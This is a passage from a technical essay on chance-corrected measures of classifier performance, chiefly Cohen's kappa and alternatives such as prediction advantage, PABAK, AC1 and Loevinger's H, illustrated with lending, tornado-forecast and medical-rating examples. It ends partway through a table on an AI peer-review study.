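A more serious alternative to the random classifier is the constant rule, which rejects everyone when most applicants are unqualified and accepts everyone when most are qualified. *The Prediction Advantage* (El-Yaniv, Geifman and Wiener, 2017) argues that a classifier should beat this rule. Its score, the prediction advantage, is the fraction by which a classifier reduces the constant rule's errors. The lender that accepts 200 people makes 140 errors and the constant rule makes 200, so the lender's prediction advantage is 1 − 140/200 = 0.30.

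They accept kappa for two raters, because neither rater knows how often the other uses each category, but they object to it for classifiers. A learning algorithm trains on labelled examples, so it can estimate the base rate and use it to do better than random guessing without looking at a single application. In the example, it would reject everyone and be right 80% of the time. On this view, kappa compares the lender with a baseline that is too weak.

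The prediction advantage is never higher than kappa. Kappa measures the proportional reduction in errors relative to a random classifier, while the prediction advantage measures it relative to the constant rule, which is at least as accurate as any random classifier on average. When the constant rule is more accurate than a classifier, the classifier's prediction advantage is negative, but its kappa can still be well above zero.

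El-Yaniv and colleagues show that researchers overlook this. In the Haberman dataset, a standard collection of records on survival after breast cancer surgery, the smaller class contains 26.47% of cases, so a classifier that always predicts the larger class has that error rate. They list nine papers that reported classifiers with error rates close to this or worse. One of the nine, with an error rate of 27%, was by two of the researchers who compiled the list.

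Whether to use the constant rule or the random classifier as the baseline depends on what the comparison is for. If the acceptance rate is fixed from outside, rejecting everyone isn't an option. A bank that has decided to make 200 loans would have to choose 200 people at random if its scores were worthless. If the lender is free to accept nobody, the constant rule is a real alternative, and a classifier that can't beat it needs some other justification. But the prediction advantage can't settle which of two classifiers is better at telling applicants apart when the two accept different shares. El-Yaniv and colleagues list it as a basic property of their measure that it ranks classifiers in the same order as their error rates, so it depends on the acceptance rate just as accuracy does.

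Prediction advantage and kappa give opposite results for Finley's tornado forecasts. He made 95 errors, while never forecasting a tornado would have produced 51, so his prediction advantage is 1 − 95/51 = −0.86, well below that of a forecaster who knows nothing. His kappa is 0.355, well above chance.

*Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) describes a thought experiment about Finley's tornado forecasts. Finley forecast almost twice as many tornadoes as observers reported, which Stephenson thinks was mostly because observers were sparse. Finley could have removed the excess by flipping a coin after each tornado forecast and keeping the forecast only if the coin came up heads. That would have given about 14 hits, 37 false alarms, 37 misses and 2,715 correct forecasts of no tornado.

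| | Original forecasts | After the coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes forecast | 100 | 51 |
| Tornadoes hit | 28 | 14 |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 97.4% |
| Prediction advantage | −0.86 | −0.45 |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.26 |

If Finley had changed a random half of his tornado forecasts to "no tornado", his accuracy and prediction advantage would both have improved, but he would have missed half of the tornadoes he correctly forecast. His kappa would have fallen, as it should if the aim is to measure what he knew about tornadoes.

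This is true in general. Suppose a lender that does better than chance keeps each of its acceptances with probability f and turns the rest into rejections at random. On average t becomes ft and q becomes fq, and after dividing top and bottom by f, kappa for these average counts is

κ = 2(t − pq) / [p/f + q(1 − 2p)].

As f gets smaller, p/f gets larger, so kappa falls. But accuracy rises whenever fewer than half of the accepted applicants are qualified. A lender can therefore often raise its accuracy, but not its kappa, by randomly rejecting some of the applicants it would have accepted.

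Finley had real skill, but that doesn't mean anyone should have acted on his forecasts. Compared with issuing no warnings, he correctly warned of 28 tornadoes and raised 72 false alarms. His warnings were worth issuing if missing a tornado is more than 72/28, or about 2.6, times as bad as a false alarm. Accuracy and the prediction advantage both treat the two errors as equally bad, so they favour issuing no warnings. Murphy quotes Nichols, another writer in the dispute, as saying in 1890 that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might be too low for an ordinary weather prediction. Kappa doesn't account for how bad each error is either. A positive kappa shows that the forecasts and the tornadoes were connected, but the decision to issue a warning also depends on the harm each error does.

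### Chance in published comparisons of classifiers

Machine-learning researchers were slower than psychologists to adopt the correction. In *What's Wrong with Hit Ratio?*, Ben-David (2006) argued that every scientific report on classifier accuracy (also called hit ratio) should be required to include kappa, though he granted that kappa has shortcomings of its own. In *A Lot of Randomness Is Hiding in Accuracy* (2007), he compared the two measures for five classifiers on fifteen datasets and found that more than a third of the correct answers were attributable to chance.

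The share can be much higher when there are only two outcomes and one is rare. The lender that accepts 200 people makes 860 correct decisions, and a random classifier with the same acceptance rate would make 680, or 79% as many. The 680 is only the number that somebody with no information would also have got right, not a count of the lender's lucky guesses. The lender's decisions all came from the same scores, so its correct decisions can't be sorted into skilled and lucky ones.

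Leaving chance in the accuracy figures can distort a ranking of classifiers if chance contributes more to some than to others. Ben-David and Frank give an example of such unequal contributions from lending in *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models versus "Hand Crafted" Expert Systems*. They had 390 consumer loan decisions from a large Israeli financial institution, together with the correct ratings, which fell into ten grades. The institution used an expert system, a program of rules that its builders wrote after interviewing human experts. Ben-David and Frank compared it with 36 machine-learning models.

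| | Accuracy | Rank by accuracy | Kappa | Rank by kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 48.7% | 1 | 0.329 | 1 |
| Single if-then rule | 47.7% | 2 | 0.267 | 11 |
| Expert system | 43.3% | 21 | 0.312 | 3 |
| Always the commonest grade | 29.2% | 37 | 0 | 37 |

The expert system moves from 21st place to third. Its accuracy and kappa imply that a random classifier that gave out each grade as often as the expert system did would have been right about 18% of the time. For the model with a single if-then rule, the equivalent random classifier would have been right about 29% of the time, almost the same as always giving the most common grade. That model gives the most common grade to every applicant its rule doesn't cover, so it probably gave out that grade very often and got many of its correct answers that way. The expert system apparently spread its answers over more grades, which makes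 correct answers by chance less likely.

With only 390 loans, both rankings are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the expert system's kappa runs from about 0.23 to 0.39, which includes the kappas of most models in the study. No model beat the expert system by a statistically significant margin on either measure.

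## The range of kappa, and why high accuracy can go with a low kappa

A kappa of 0 means the lender accepts qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate. Accuracy can still be high when kappa is 0. For example, never forecasting a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time in Finley's districts. A negative kappa means the lender accepts unqualified applicants at a higher rate than qualified ones. Reversing every decision would make kappa positive, so a large negative value may mean somebody has swapped the labels.

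### The largest and smallest possible values

In the notation of the earlier sections, kappa is

κ = 2(t − pq) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)].

Once the base rate p and the acceptance rate q are fixed, only t can vary, and kappa rises with it. The largest possible t is the smaller of p and q, which gives

- largest kappa if q is at most p: 2q(1 − p) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]
- largest kappa if q is at least p: 2p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)].

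In each case the numerator is twice the smaller of the two terms in the denominator, so the fraction is 1 only when those two terms are equal, which happens only when p = q.

The smallest possible t is 0 if the accepted group and the qualified group can avoid overlapping. If p + q is more than 1, they have to overlap by at least p + q − 1. This gives

- smallest kappa if p + q is at most 1: −2pq / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]
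- smallest kappa if p + q is at least 1: −2(1 − p)(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)].

For the lender with 200 qualified people among 1,000 applicants, the limits are as follows.

| Acceptance rate | Smallest possible kappa | Five-band classifier | Largest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.15 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | −0.25 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 0.4 | −0.36 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | −0.43 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

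At an acceptance rate of 0.6 the five-band classifier has a kappa of only 0.25, but a perfect ranking would reach just 0.29. (Some authors divide kappa by its largest possible value for this reason, which a later section discusses.)

Kappa can be −1 only if every decision is wrong and p and q are both one half. When p + q is at most 1, the smallest possible kappa is −1 only if 4pq = p + q. In this case, 4pq ≤ (p + q)² ≤ p + q. The first two quantities are equal only if p = q, and the last two are equal, for rates above 0, only if p + q = 1. Both rates must therefore be one half. The case where p + q is more than 1 works the same way with acceptance and rejection swapped. If 20% of applicants are qualified, a lender that gets every decision wrong accepts the other 80% and has a kappa of −0.47.

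Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give the lower limit of kappa as −R/(1 − R), its value when accuracy is 0. This limit can be much too low, because most combinations of p and q don't allow an accuracy of 0. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, consider two raters who each say yes in 90% of cases. The raters can disagree in at most 20% of cases, so they must agree in at least 80%. Chance agreement, R, is 82%, so the lowest possible kappa is only slightly below 0, at −0.11, whereas −R/(1 − R) is about −4.6.

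### Two slips in Žliobaitė's paper, and the undefined case

Kappa ranges from −1 to 1, since a classifier can do worse than chance. Žliobaitė mistakenly gives the range as 0 to 1, as do other papers, including *Intra-Rater and Inter-Rater Reliability of a Medical Record Abstraction Study*.

Her other slip is in a footnote, which states that kappa is always 1 for a classifier that accepts everybody. The correct value is 0. If q = 1, the classifier is right about exactly the qualified applicants, so A = p. The random accuracy is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is also p. Therefore

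κ = (p − p)/(1 − p) = 0.

A classifier that rejects everybody also has a kappa of 0. Elsewhere in her own paper, random classifiers have a kappa of 0 at any acceptance rate, and a classifier that accepts everybody is the random classifier with q = 1.

Neither slip affects her results. The kappas she reports for trained classifiers lie between 0.42 and 0.57. She wrote the footnote to argue that kappa behaves consistently at extreme acceptance rates. That is correct, because on any dataset that contains both kinds of applicant, kappa is 0 when a classifier accepts everyone or no one.

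Kappa is undefined when 1 − R = 0, because the formula becomes 0/0. This happens only if everyone is qualified and the lender accepts everyone, or if nobody is qualified and the lender accepts nobody. If only one of the two rates, the share qualified or the share accepted, is 0 or 1, kappa is 0.

Published tables sometimes report a number where kappa is undefined. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters agreed about all 14 models. When raters agree completely, kappa is 1 if they used more than one score and undefined if they used only one, so the 0.00 probably stands for an undefined value. The paper also reports 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters agreed about 13 of the 14 models. That value is correct if one rater gave every model the same score.

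### How kappa depends on the base rate

Kappa also changes when a classifier with fixed true and false positive rates meets a different population. Write TPR and FPR for the two rates. Since t = p × TPR and q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR,

t − pq = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR),

and so

κ = 2p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)].

The classifier in Baygin and colleagues' base-rate example accepts 80% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones. As positive cases get rarer, its accuracy rises but its kappa falls.

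| Base rate | Acceptance rate | Accuracy | Random accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 17% | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 10.7% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.12 |

With a base rate of 1%, only 10 of 1,000 applicants are qualified. The classifier accepts 8 of them, along with 99 unqualified people, and makes 101 errors. A random classifier with the same acceptance rate would make about 115 on average, so the classifier reduces errors by only 12%. It still accepts qualified people eight times as often as unqualified ones. But almost all the errors are now wrong acceptances, and accepting 8 qualified people instead of about one hardly changes the total.

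A lower base rate doesn't always lower kappa. The five-band lender that accepts 200 people has a true positive rate of 65% and a false positive rate of 8.75%. If those rates stayed the same, its kappa would be 0.56 at a base rate of 50%, about 0.59 at 30%, 0.56 at 20% and 0.19 at 2%. Kappa equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate when the base rate is one half or equals the acceptance rate.

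### Feinstein and Cicchetti's two paradoxes

In 1990 Feinstein and Cicchetti described two ways kappa behaves unexpectedly, which they called paradoxes. They considered two raters, neither of whom has the true answer. Shankar and Bangdiwala illustrate both paradoxes with tables of 100 cases.

| | Both yes | Only A yes | Only B yes | Both no | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
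| Paradox 1, balanced answers | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Paradox 1, mostly yes | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Paradox 2, similar totals | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Paradox 2, opposite totals | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

In the first paradox, two pairs of raters agree equally often, but kappa is much lower for the pair that mostly says yes. In the second, one pair has a rater who says yes to 60 cases and another who says yes to 70, while the raters in the other pair say yes to 60 and 30. The two pairs again agree equally often, but kappa is higher for the second pair, whose totals differ more. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves that this second pattern holds in general.

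Both follow from rewriting the random accuracy:

R = 1/2 + (2p − 1)(2q − 1)/2.

R is above one half when p and q are on the same side of one half, and below one half when they are on opposite sides. It gets closer to 1 as p and q both move towards 0 or both move towards 1. When accuracy is fixed and below 1, a higher R means a lower kappa.

The second paradox looks much less strange if rater A's answers are true labels and rater B is a classifier. Of the 100 people, 60 are qualified. One classifier accepts 70 people, of whom 45 are qualified; choosing 70 at random would find 42 on average. The other accepts 30, of whom 25 are qualified; choosing 30 at random would find 18 on average. The second classifier has learned more about who is qualified, which justifies its higher kappa.

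The first paradox is common in practice. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. They both said yes for 52 of those eyes and no for the other, and kappa was only 0.18. In an altered version of the data, the 53 agreements were split into 27 yeses and 26 noes, and kappa rose to 0.77.

Researchers interpret such results differently. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), which compares the failures of AI systems from different providers, found 95.1% agreement where chance would give 93.0%, and a kappa of 0.29. It treats kappa as the less misleading measure of how strong the agreement is. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports 78.6% exact agreement on ratings of legal summaries and a kappa of −0.11, calculated with partial credit for near misses. It attributes the low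 value to the kappa paradox, because most ratings fell into one category.

### The adjusted kappa

Byrt and colleagues responded to the paradoxes in 1993 with a *prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa* (PABAK). They also proposed reporting two indexes beside kappa. The bias index is the difference between the counts of the two kinds of disagreement, divided by the number of cases. For a classifier, it is q − p or p − q, depending on the order of subtraction. The prevalence index is the same calculation for the two kinds of agreement, which gives p + q − 1.

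The adjustment sets both indexes to 0, as if the two kinds of agreement were equally common and so were the two kinds of disagreement. Then p = q = 1/2 and R = 1/2, and kappa becomes

adjusted kappa = (A − 1/2)/(1 − 1/2) = 2A − 1.

The effect can be large. *Measuring agreement between decision support reminders* reports a kappa of 0.28 and an adjusted kappa of 0.91 for one medical reminder, and 0.10 and 0.85 for another. The adjusted values correspond to raw agreement of about 95% and 92%.

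But 2A − 1 is the fair-coin correction from the previous section. The adjusted kappa therefore ranks classifiers in the same order as accuracy and doesn't help compare classifiers with different acceptance rates. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape*, which used the adjusted kappa to compare ratings of street features, warns that it doesn't measure the same agreement as kappa and recommends reporting it only in addition to kappa.

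### Is a low kappa a fault?

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed another alternative, AC1. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Gwet objected that kappa's chance term uses all the ratings, as though the raters had assigned every one at random. AC1 assumes that raters guess in only some cases, with yes and no equally likely. Its chance term is 2m(1 − m), where m is the average of the two raters' yes rates. This term falls as the answers become more one-sided, whereas kappa's rises.

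The objection has some merit for two doctors, who may be certain about most patients and guess about a few. It is weaker for a classifier, because kappa's baseline isn't meant to describe how the lender made its decisions.

Vach and Gerke reject AC1 as a substitute for kappa. They point out that high agreement becomes easier to reach as answers become more one-sided, so a measure of agreement beyond chance should fall if the agreement rate stays the same. In their example of two raters who each say yes in 90% of cases and disagree as often as possible, AC1 is 0.76. They also show that AC1 can be close to 1 when two raters' answers are unrelated.

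The five-band example shows how misleading this would be for classifiers. AC1 is 0.76 for a lender that rejects everyone and 0.55 for the lender that accepts 400 people, although the first lender does not distinguish between applicants. Kappa is 0 for the first and 0.41 for the second.

A more extreme table from Shankar and Bangdiwala has 90 cases where both raters say yes, 5 where only the first does, 5 where only the second does, and none where both say no. Agreement is 0.90, kappa is −0.05 and AC1 is 0.89. Shankar and Bangdiwala count the low value against kappa and recommend a different statistic, which gives 0.895. But if one rater is the truth and the other is a classifier, the classifier rejects five people, all of them qualified, and accepts all five unqualified people. Accepting 95 people at random would do slightly better on average, so the low kappa describes the classifier's performance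 correctly.

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* quotes a related reply from Kraemer and colleagues (2002), who said that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the subjects are nearly all alike. If 99% of applicants are unqualified, a test will include few qualified ones, so it gives little evidence of whether a classifier can recognize them.

The critics are still right that kappa doesn't measure what some readers want to know. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* gives an example of two rheumatologists who judge 46 radiographs for signs of progression and agree on 38. Kappa is higher if they see progression in 37% of the radiographs than if they see it in 80%, but the agreement rate is 83% in both cases. A doctor who wants to know how often a colleague would give the same answer needs the agreement rate. Kappa measures how much of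 the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved.

The base rate is less of a problem for kappa when several classifiers assess the same applicants. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, acknowledge this defence but reject it, arguing that kappa can still give a worse classifier a higher score when the true labels are the same. The comparison with the Matthews correlation below covers this objection.

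### Classifiers tested on different populations

Kappas from populations with different base rates can't be ranked directly. Suppose one classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, and a second has rates of 75% and 15%. The first is better on both counts. Its kappa is 0.53 in a population where 10% of people are qualified. The second classifier's kappa is 0.60 in a population where 50% are qualified, but it would be only 0.40 in the first population.

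Anyone with a classifier's full confusion table can make this conversion by putting the two rates and a new p into the formula. Flight and Julious (2015), in *The disagreeable behaviour of the kappa statistic*, recommend considering raw agreement, the largest attainable kappa and the adjusted kappa alongside kappa itself. These figures help explain why a kappa is low, but they can all be calculated from the confusion table.

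The conversion assumes that the true and false positive rates carry over to the new population, but they may not. For *Measuring Diagnostic Agreement*, Langenbucher, Labouvie and Morgenstern (1996) interviewed 370 substance users and compared diagnoses under the third and fourth editions of the DSM, the American manual of psychiatric disorders. They repeated the comparison in narrower groups, first among people who had used a given drug more than experimentally, then among people with at least one sign of dependence on it.

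| Sample, for opiates | Base rate under the newer edition | TPR of the older edition | FPR of the older edition | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 16% | 97% | 3% | 0.90 |
| More than experimental use | 46% | 97% | 12% | 0.84 |
| At least one sign of dependence | 66% | 97% | 27% | 0.73 |

If the false positive rate had stayed at 3%, the formula would give a kappa of about 0.93 in the last group. The observed kappa was 0.73, because the people who dropped out of the sample were the easy cases. For example, someone who has never taken opiates is clearly not dependent on them under either edition. The three groups overlap and the study covers only four kinds of drug, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

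Something similar could happen in lending. If an advertising campaign brings in many applicants with no income, the base rate falls, but the false positive rate probably falls too, since these applicants are easy to reject. Kappa could then go up or down. To know how well a classifier will work on a new population, a lender has to test it on people from that population.

Using kappa to choose the threshold can cause a related problem, which Holzmann and Klar (2024) describe in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*. Their threshold is how many times more common an applicant's characteristics must be among qualified people than among unqualified people for the classifier to accept the applicant. In their standard model, where both groups follow normal distributions, the threshold that maximizes kappa grows without limit as qualified people become rarer, so the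 classifier ends up accepting almost none of them.

Their remedy is a *robust kappa*, with a constant d above 0 that the user chooses. If D = 1 − R is kappa's room for improvement,

robust kappa = [d/(d + D)] × (TPR − FPR) + [D/(d + D)] × κ.

This is a weighted average of kappa and Youden's J, which is TPR − FPR. When the base rate is low and the classifier accepts few people, D is small and most of the weight goes to J, which doesn't depend on the base rate if TPR and FPR stay fixed. With d = 0.1, the classifier that accepts 80% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones has a robust kappa of 0.70, 0.58 and 0.39 at base rates of 50%, 10% and 1%. Its ordinary kappa is 0.70, 0.53 and 0.12 at the same base rates.

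The constant d also limits the threshold. Holzmann and Klar prove that, for base rates up to one half, the best threshold for robust kappa can't exceed (1 + d)/d, which is 11 when d = 0.1 and lower for larger d. But the constant only reduces the dependence on the base rate, and two people who choose different values of d may rank the same classifiers differently. Robust kappa also no longer has kappa's simple interpretation as a reduction in errors relative to chance.

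### Verbal labels

Many papers translate kappa into words, usually with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values below 0 are "poor" agreement, 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch had no data to support these boundaries. They acknowledged that the scale was arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but recommended it as a useful guideline. Fleiss later offered a different scale, with "poor" below 0.40 and "excellent" above 0.75, so a kappa of 0.35 is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale but "poor" on his.

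No fixed scale of labels for kappa can work across different base rates and acceptance rates. The classifier that accepts 80% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people has a "substantial" kappa when half the population is qualified, a "moderate" one at a base rate of 10% and a "slight" one at 1%. In the five-band example, a lender that accepts 400 people can't score above "moderate" even with a perfect ranking, because its largest possible kappa is 0.55.

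Kappa also depends on the number of categories. Suppose two observers are each right 85% of the time, independently, and spread their errors evenly over the wrong categories. With two equally common categories their kappa is 0.49, and with ten it is 0.69, though their accuracy is the same.

Some researchers apply the Landis and Koch labels to AC1, which is usually larger than kappa. Vach and Gerke object that the labels were meant for kappa alone. They say that pressing researchers to switch from kappa to AC1 while keeping the labels is an attempt at "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

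### Sampling error when one class is small

A kappa computed from a test set is an estimate, and it can be a poor one if the test set contains few people from one class. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 cases, of which 10 are positive. The classifier finds 5 of the 10 and raises no false alarms, so its accuracy is 0.95 and its kappa is 0.64.

Suppose the classifier finds half of all positive cases and never labels a negative case as positive. In repeated samples of 10 positive and 90 negative cases, the number of positive cases it finds would vary by chance.

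| Positive cases found, out of 10 | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

About 89% of samples would fall within this table. Accuracy varies by only four percentage points, but kappa ranges from "moderate" to "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale.

Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt's large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.15 for the kappa of 0.64. A classifier with the same accuracy on 50 positive and 50 negative cases would have a kappa of 0.90 with a standard error of about 0.04. Adding negative cases to the first test set would barely reduce the uncertainty, which comes mainly from having only 10 positives. For the five-band lender that accepts 200 of 1,000 applicants, the standard error is about 0.03, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.50 to 0.63.

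The large-sample formula is unreliable when classes are small. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer the *bootstrap*, which draws many new samples, with replacement, from the test data and recalculates kappa for each. They warn against treating related decisions as independent. If a test set contains several loan applications from the same person, for instance, the bootstrap should draw people and keep each person's applications together, because drawing single applications would usually make the interval too narrow. To compare two classifiers on the same applicants, one can recalculate both kappas in every new sample and see how much their difference varies.

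## Whether kappa makes different acceptance rates comparable

Žliobaitė recommended kappa for comparing classifiers that accept different shares of the same applicants. Her argument rests on three claims:

- The accuracy a classifier can reach by chance depends on its acceptance rate.
- A classifier's skill is whatever accuracy it has beyond chance.
- A comparison should therefore use the accuracy beyond chance, scaled so that a perfect classifier scores 1.

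The five-band lender is a good test of this argument because its scores, and so how well it ranks applicants, stay the same however many it accepts. Its kappa is 0.46 when it accepts 100 applicants, 0.56 at 200, 0.41 at 400 and 0.25 at 600. If kappa removed the effect of the acceptance rate, these values would be about the same.

### One ranking, four kappas

The claim about chance is correct. In the example, random accuracy falls from 0.74 at an acceptance rate of 0.1 to 0.44 at 0.6. Kappa subtracts random accuracy, so a random classifier scores 0 on average, whatever its acceptance rate.

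The acceptance rate also limits how high accuracy can go, and subtracting R doesn't remove that limit. Suppose half of all applicants were qualified. Random accuracy would then be 0.5 at every acceptance rate, so there would be no differences for a chance correction to remove. But a lender with perfect scores would have an accuracy of only 0.6 if it accepted 10% of applicants, and 1 if it accepted 50%.

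Whether the claim about skill holds depends on what "skill" means. If it means the ability to rank applicants, the five-band lender has the same skill at every threshold, but its improvement over chance varies between 0.12 and 0.18. If it means the quality of the decisions, the variation makes sense, because the lender makes different decisions at each threshold. Kappa measures the quality of decisions and is a less reliable guide to which lender has better scores.

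Most of the trouble comes from the scaling. Kappa divides the improvement over chance by 1 − R, the distance from chance to perfect accuracy. When the acceptance rate differs from the base rate, part of that distance is out of reach:

1 − R = (highest possible accuracy − R) + |p − q|.

| Acceptance rate | Improvement over chance, A − R | Distance to perfect accuracy, 1 − R | Part within reach | Part out of reach | Kappa |
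|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The lender's accuracy is 0.18 above chance whether it accepts 200 people or 400. But its kappa falls from 0.56 to 0.41 when it accepts 400, because the gap between chance and perfect accuracy grows from 0.32 to 0.44. Any lender that accepts 400 people can close little more than half of that 0.44 gap.

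No useful ranking can have the same kappa at every acceptance rate. Kappa is 0 when a classifier accepts nobody and 0 when it accepts everybody. A useful ranking has a positive kappa somewhere in between, so its kappa must rise and then fall as the threshold moves.

Kappa shows the same rise and fall in avalanche forecasting. In 2004 Heierli and colleagues tested a method that looks up the past days most similar to today and forecasts an avalanche if at least k of them had one. Raising k produces fewer avalanche forecasts but leaves the ranking of days unchanged. Ebert and Milne report that kappa peaked at k = 3 on Swiss data, with a base rate of 7%, and at k = 5 on Scottish data, with a base rate of 20%. Accuracy kept rising with k before levelling off. On the Swiss data, a forecaster who never predicted an avalanche would have been right about 93% of the time.

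### Chosen and imposed acceptance rates

Whether kappa should fall when the lender accepts 400 people depends on why it accepted that many. If the lender was free to set its own threshold, the lower kappa is fair, because the lender could have left out the 200 extra people it accepted from band 3, of whom only 40 were qualified.

Now suppose that a public programme obliges the lender to make 400 loans. At least 200 of them will go to unqualified people, however good the scores are, and those errors still lower the lender's kappa. Kappa can therefore be higher for the worse scoring system. A lender with perfect scores and a quota of 400 has a kappa of 0.55, while the five-band lender with a quota of 200 has a kappa of 0.56.

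Even for a lender that chose its acceptance rate, the lower kappa is fair only if the two kinds of error are about equally bad. Wattenberg and colleagues' hypothetical bank loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan. If it accepted 200 people instead of 100, its $10,000 profit would become a $10,000 loss, but its kappa would rise from 0.46 to 0.56.

### Loevinger's H

An obvious repair is to replace perfect accuracy in the denominator with the highest accuracy possible at the given base rate and acceptance rate. The result is *Loevinger's H*:

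H = (A − R)/(highest possible accuracy − R) = (t − pq)/(min(p, q) − pq).

For the five-band lender, the table above gives an H of 0.12/0.16 = 0.75 at an acceptance rate of 0.1, and 0.18/0.32 = 0.56, 0.18/0.24 = 0.75 and 0.14/0.16 = 0.88 at the next three rates. A perfect ranking has an H of 1 at every rate between 0 and 1, and a random classifier has an average H of 0.

Benini discussed H in 1901, and Loevinger described it in the 1940s for comparing questions in a test. Two questions have an H of 1 if everyone who passes the harder one also passes the easier one, even though more people pass the easier one. Warrens (2008) proves in *On association coefficients for 2X2 tables* that dividing kappa by its largest possible value gives H. He also proves that any measure that is a linear function of accuracy once p and q are fixed becomes H if you subtract its chance value and rescale it so that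 its highest attainable value is 1, in either order. Accuracy, kappa and the Matthews correlation all become H this way.

H is also easy to interpret, although its meaning changes at the base rate:

- if q is at most p, H = (share of accepted applicants who are qualified − p)/(1 − p)
- if q is at least p, H = (true positive rate − q)/(1 − q).

If a lender accepts fewer people than are qualified, it has to reject some qualified applicants, so H depends on the share of accepted applicants who are qualified. H depends instead on the share of qualified applicants the lender accepts when it accepts more people than are qualified, because some wrong acceptances are then unavoidable.

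Žliobaitė already used this kind of denominator for discrimination, when she divided the difference between men's and women's acceptance rates by the largest difference possible. If m is the share of men, that maximum is the smaller of q/m and (1 − q)/(1 − m), and a classifier reaches it by accepting every man before any woman. Her discrimination score can therefore reach 1 at any acceptance rate. For accuracy she divided by 1 − R instead, so a perfect ranking gets a kappa of 1 only if the acceptance rate equals the base rate. She would have got H if she had normalized accuracy the same way as discrimination, and she doesn't explain why she treated them differently.

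H doesn't make acceptance rates comparable either. The five-band lender's H is lowest, at 0.56, when it accepts 200 people and highest when it accepts 600, which is the opposite of kappa's pattern. Suppose a weaker lender has 70 qualified people in its top 100 and 120 in its top 200, compared with 80 and 130 for the five-band lender.

| | 100 accepted | 200 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, five-band lender | 0.46 | 0.56 |
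| Kappa, weaker lender | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| H, five-band lender | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| H, weaker lender | 0.63 | 0.50 |

When both lenders accept the same number of people, the five-band lender has the higher kappa and the higher H. If the weaker lender accepts 200 people and the five-band lender accepts 100, the weaker lender has the higher kappa, 0.50 against 0.46. If the weaker lender accepts 100 and the five-band lender accepts 200, the weaker lender has the higher H, 0.63 against 0.56. A confusion table describes a ranking at a single threshold, so we can't use either measure to work out how the same ranking would have done at another threshold.

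### The coherence objection

Ebert and Milne argue, more fundamentally, that kappa embodies "no coherent conception of best possible performance". For the lender that accepts 400 people, kappa's denominator is a perfect accuracy of 1 minus a random accuracy of 0.56. An accuracy of 1 is possible only for a lender that accepts exactly 200 people, while the 0.56 is for a lender that accepts 400, so the two numbers can't belong to the same lender.

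There are two ways to make the ideal consistent. Holding the number of acceptances at 400 makes the best possible accuracy 0.80 and leads to H. Letting the ideal lender accept 200 people and subtracting the random accuracy for 200 leads to Youden's J, the measure they prefer. Kappa, H and J agree when the acceptance rate equals the base rate.

They accept that H is coherent but have two objections. The first is that H is 1 whenever a forecaster makes no errors of one kind, however many it makes of the other. They think only a forecaster that makes no errors at all should score 1. A lender that accepts a single applicant, who happens to be qualified, has an H of 1 and a kappa of 0.008. A lender that picked one of the 1,000 applicants at random would get the same H one time in five.

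A study of AI peer review tested almost exactly this case. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and compared its verdicts with the conference's decisions. They told one version of the model to lean towards rejection and another towards acceptance.

| | Told to be critical | Told to be permissive |
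|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.536 | 0.468 |
| Average share correct in the two classes | 0.501 | 0.503 |
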